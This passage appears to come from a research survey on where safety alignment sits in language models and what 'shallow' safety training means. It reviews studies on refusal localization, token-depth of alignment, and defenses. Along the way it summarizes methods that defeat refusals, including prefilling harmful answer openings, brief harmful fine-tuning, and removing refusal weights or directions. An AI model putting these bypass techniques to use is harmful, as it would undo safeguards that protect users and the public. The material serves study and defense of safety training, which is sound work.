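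Granularity can change the result even when everything else stays fixed. For high anchors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attribution patching scored 0.46 when it ranked whole components and 0.91 when it ranked edges. A higher score means that a smaller part of the network recovers the effect. In the RealSafe pair from *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copying the MLP weights of layer 8 alone restored 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three prompt collections, while copying those of layers 8 and 9 together restored 2, 3 and 2. These counts are small and noisy, but they show that the effect of copying a block of layers need not equal the sum of the effects of copying each layer alone.

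Rank correlation uses the whole map, whereas comparing the top few layers depends heavily on where the list ends. The correlation also needs to be compared with what chance would produce. For two unrelated rankings of 32 layers, a rank correlation beyond ±0.35 occurs about 5% of the time. With only eight blocks, that threshold rises to ±0.74. Neighboring layers often have similar scores, which makes high correlations more likely by chance. To allow for this, a researcher could repeatedly shift one map along the network by a random number of layers, wrapping the end around to the start, and recompute the correlation each time.

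For single weights, the best baseline is a random set that resembles the selected one. Orgad and colleagues matched their random weights to the selected ones in both number and magnitude, because zeroing a large weight is a bigger change than zeroing a small one.

The comparison also needs a behavior whose location is known in advance, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. Zhang and Wang cite *InterpBench* (2024), which evaluates interpretability methods on semi-synthetic transformers. For refusal, researchers could train a base model to refuse while letting only the MLP weights in four chosen layers change. Weight swapping should then find those layers. Activation patching might instead point to later attention heads that carry the refusal signal. Both results would be correct, because weight swapping locates the weights that training changed and activation patching locates the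 components that carry the signal.

A second version could plant refusal twice. Researchers would train two separate groups of layers to produce refusals, each in its own copy of the base model, and then combine both sets of changes in one model. If each group still works in the combined model, ablating one at a time should leave refusal largely intact, while copying either group's weights into the base model should make it refuse. This would test the effect of redundancy in a real language model, where the two groups might also interfere with each other. However, ordinary safety training can change every layer, so a method that finds refusal planted in four layers could still miss it in a normally trained model.

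## What "shallow" safety training means

Researchers often call safety training "shallow", but they use the word for at least five different claims, each of which needs its own measurement. The best known is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

| Claim | Measurement | Example |
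|---|---|---|
| Training mainly changes the first few output tokens | Difference between the aligned and base models' predictions at each token position | Qi and colleagues: large differences only near the start, in Llama-2 and Gemma |
| Refusal depends on few weights | Refusals lost when those weights are set to zero | Wei and colleagues: under 3% of weights in Llama-2 |
| Refusal depends on few directions in activation space | Refusals lost when a direction is removed | Arditi and colleagues: one direction in each of 13 chat models |
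| A small move in weight space undoes refusal | Distance, or number of training steps, before refusal fails | Yang and colleagues: Llama-2 tolerated 13 times less change in the harmful direction than in the alignment direction |
| Training changes refusals but not the underlying abilities | Quality of harmful answers once refusal is disabled | Orgad and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.67 out of 1 for harmfulness |

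### The first few tokens

Refusals tend to start the same way. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B's chat version began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made the base versions of both models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that people who open with a refusal rarely go on to comply, so safety training could make a model pass normal tests by changing only how its answers begin.

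To see whether chat models rely on this shortcut, the researchers compared each one with its base model along harmful answers written in advance. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions:

KL = sum over possible next tokens of p_aligned × log(p_aligned / p_base)

The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. It also includes any changes that general instruction training made to how a model opens an answer, so part of the early peak may be unrelated to safety.

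A change confined to the opening can make a whole harmful answer very unlikely. Suppose training lowers the probability of the answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and changes nothing else. The answer becomes 500 times less likely, but if that token appears, the model continues exactly as the base model would. Llama-2-7B-chat behaved somewhat like this. It never produced harmful content when it wrote the answer from the start, but it did so 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time with the first 40.

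### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to the examples that models learn from. People rarely write a response that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalize. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in preference data, where the signal that distinguishes the preferred answer is often concentrated in its early tokens.

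Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the pattern can arise even when a model trains on complete refusals, because a base model tends to continue what it has begun. If the model already gives the correct next token probability p, training pushes up that token's logit with strength 1 − p. The push is 0.95 for a first token with probability 0.05, but only 0.01 for a later token with probability 0.99.

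The theorem assumes that, beyond some position, the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The first training step then barely changes the predictions beyond that position, so the assumption still nearly holds for the second step, and so on. The theorem covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

Real models meet the assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. But Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, and at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum. Their proof bounds how sensitive the predictions are to the logits by √(2ε). This sensitivity never exceeds 0.5, so the bound is informative only if the model gives the next token a probability above 0.875.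 The theorem also limits how far training can move the weights in total. It identifies a plausible cause, but the effect is probably weaker in real models than the idealized version suggests.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming confident predictions. Young considers a model trained to reduce the expected harm of its answers while staying close to its base model. If h_t is the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens, the training signal from position t is the average of

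Cov(h_t, gradient of log p(token t | earlier tokens))

If the answer will be equally harmful whichever token comes next, h_t does not vary and the covariance is zero. Young calls the point after which this always holds the "harm horizon".

Later predictions can still change because all positions share the same weights, but Young proves that changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with harm. A high KL divergence at late tokens is therefore poor evidence of deeper safety unless the model also becomes more likely to switch to refusing partway through a response. The horizon depends on the model, though. The early tokens determine whether a response is harmful only if the model never switches to refusing later, so a model that sometimes does would, in principle, receive a training signal at later tokens too.

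### Extending safety to later tokens

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to refuse even after starting a harmful answer, using 256 harmful requests with answers that often began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. When answers started with 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the share of harmful continuations fell from 42–57% to 2.8–4.5%. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its divergence from the base model also rose at later token positions.

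Lyu and colleagues then tested whether this kind of training also helps when harmful text appears after a refusal has begun. They compared it with ordinary refusal training and with their own method, which trains the model to recover from harmful text at various points in a refusal. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-chat gave a harmful answer when the harmful text was 25 or 100 tokens long.

| Training | Harmful text at the start: 25, 100 tokens | Harmful text after a refusal began: 25, 100 tokens |
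|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3%, 84.3% | 76.6%, 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8%, 20.9% | 18.4%, 34.3% |
| Recovery at various points | 6.5%, 21.2% | 2.7%, 5.9% |

Each recovery method did best on the kind of text it was trained on. Both used 50 tokens of harmful text in training and did worse at 100 tokens than at 25. The models seem to have learned to recover in familiar situations more than to stop whenever an answer becomes harmful.

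A different approach changes the order of the training examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, starting with the pairs each model already distinguished well. Across five kinds of attack, attacks succeeded 20.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.4% after standard preference optimization.

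They also measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 9.0 with the method and 3.3 with standard training. They call this deeper alignment, but the method strengthened the effect throughout the answer without shifting it toward later tokens. The total reduction grew about threefold, slightly more than the 2.7-fold increase at the later positions. Standard training also affected those later tokens, since a reduction of 3.3 makes a typical token about 27 times less likely.

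Safeguards can also stop a harmful answer partway through without further training of the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that the tokens marking the start of the assistant's turn carry a strong signal about harm, even when inserted in the middle of an answer. Probes on these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9B refused only 0.4% of AdvBench requests, while a version trained to recover refused 58.1%. A system that stopped the answer whenever a probe detected harm caught nearly all of the harmful answers.

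A second version of the method inserts the same tokens and lets the model respond, to test whether the model can use this signal itself. Claude Sonnet 4 normally refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but with the inserted tokens it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500. The model could evidently still refuse deep into an answer, but it rarely did so in ordinary generation.

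Early tokens can also be a good place to put a safeguard. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The effect of training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Across five tests using long conversations, the share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 59.9% to between 90.4% and 92.9%, depending on the reward. Mistaken refusals on XSTest roughly doubled, from 10% to 20–22%. The trained model is much safer, even though it is still fairly shallow by the token-depth measure.

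### One kind of shallowness without another

Some of the five claims can be true of a model while others are false. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of 100 particular weights exceeds 50, and each of these weights equals 1. The model's other 7 billion weights have no effect on refusal. Setting the 100 weights to zero stops every refusal. But adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight typically changes the sum by only about 1, so the model keeps refusing, even though the noise has moved it a distance of about 8,400 in weight space. Lowering each of the 100 weights by 0.5 moves the model a distance of only 5 but stops every refusal. A model can therefore have a wide safety basin even if its refusal depends on very few weights.

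Safety training that acts through few directions can still involve many weights, since many layers can write to the same direction. Even a change to few weights can affect many tokens, since a single neuron active at every position could make harmful words less likely throughout an answer. Nguyen and colleagues likewise separate the behavioral claim about early tokens from claims that safety is concentrated in a few components. Their example of concentration is a 2026 study that traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads.

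How many tokens deep safety training reaches is related to how well it resists fine-tuning, but the two are distinct. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Strongly limiting changes to predictions for the first five tokens during such fine-tuning preserved much of the model's refusal, with the rate ending at 4.6% instead of 88.9%. When the model was fine-tuned on a harmless summarization task, the same limits kept the rate at 3.2% instead of 23.4%, with almost no loss in task performance. But the model trained to recover from harmful openings was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, so extending safety training to later tokens did not make it hard to undo.

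*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also protects safety by limiting changes to tokens during fine-tuning, but it chooses them differently. It selects the 50 vocabulary entries whose probabilities differ most between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model, so "few tokens" refers to words rather than positions. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), explanations of why fine-tuning undoes safety have focused on either the geometry of gradients or shifts in the model's outputs. Freezing weights addresses gradient geometry and constraining tokens addresses output shifts, which may partly explain why protecting high-scoring weights has had mixed results.

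### Is safety a removable layer?

The five claims could be combined into one picture, in which safety training puts a thin filter over an otherwise unchanged model, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues for only part of it. The paper argues that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without removing the model's ability to write them. It infers this from research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. This is an argument by analogy with training for reasoning, but experiments that disable refusal and still get harmful answers support the conclusion.

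Two other studies use "superficial" or "shallow" in other senses. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tries to isolate the part of alignment that only restyles the choice of tokens. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, call alignment shallow when a model rejects harmful requests without reasoning deeply about them, which leaves it vulnerable to disguised requests. A model could fail this way even if its refusals were robust at every token position.

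Several of the localization results are hard to reconcile with the view that safety training adds a filter. Pruning experiments on one model's training checkpoints suggest that later safety training also reorganized the weights that produce harmful answers, which a filter would leave unchanged. In Qwen3-4B, disabling 50 neurons mostly replaced standard refusals with warnings, so at least part of what looked like a removable safeguard was only the wording of the refusals. Some base models also refuse before any post-training, and removing what post-training added would leave those refusals in place.

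In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) accept that refusal can depend on particular directions or layers in particular models. They argue that such findings do not justify a general distinction between "deep" and "shallow" alignment, and that bypassing refusal does not by itself show how training produced it. Their caution applies less to the refusal direction, which has been found in many models, than to the claim that a small set of neurons controls the form of refusals, since the evidence for that comes mainly from one model.

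A result that holds in many models may still not cover all of safety. A small component can be necessary for refusal because larger mechanisms act through it, but other mechanisms may not need it. For example, with a safety system prompt, Llama-2-7B kept most of its refusals after its refusal direction was removed.
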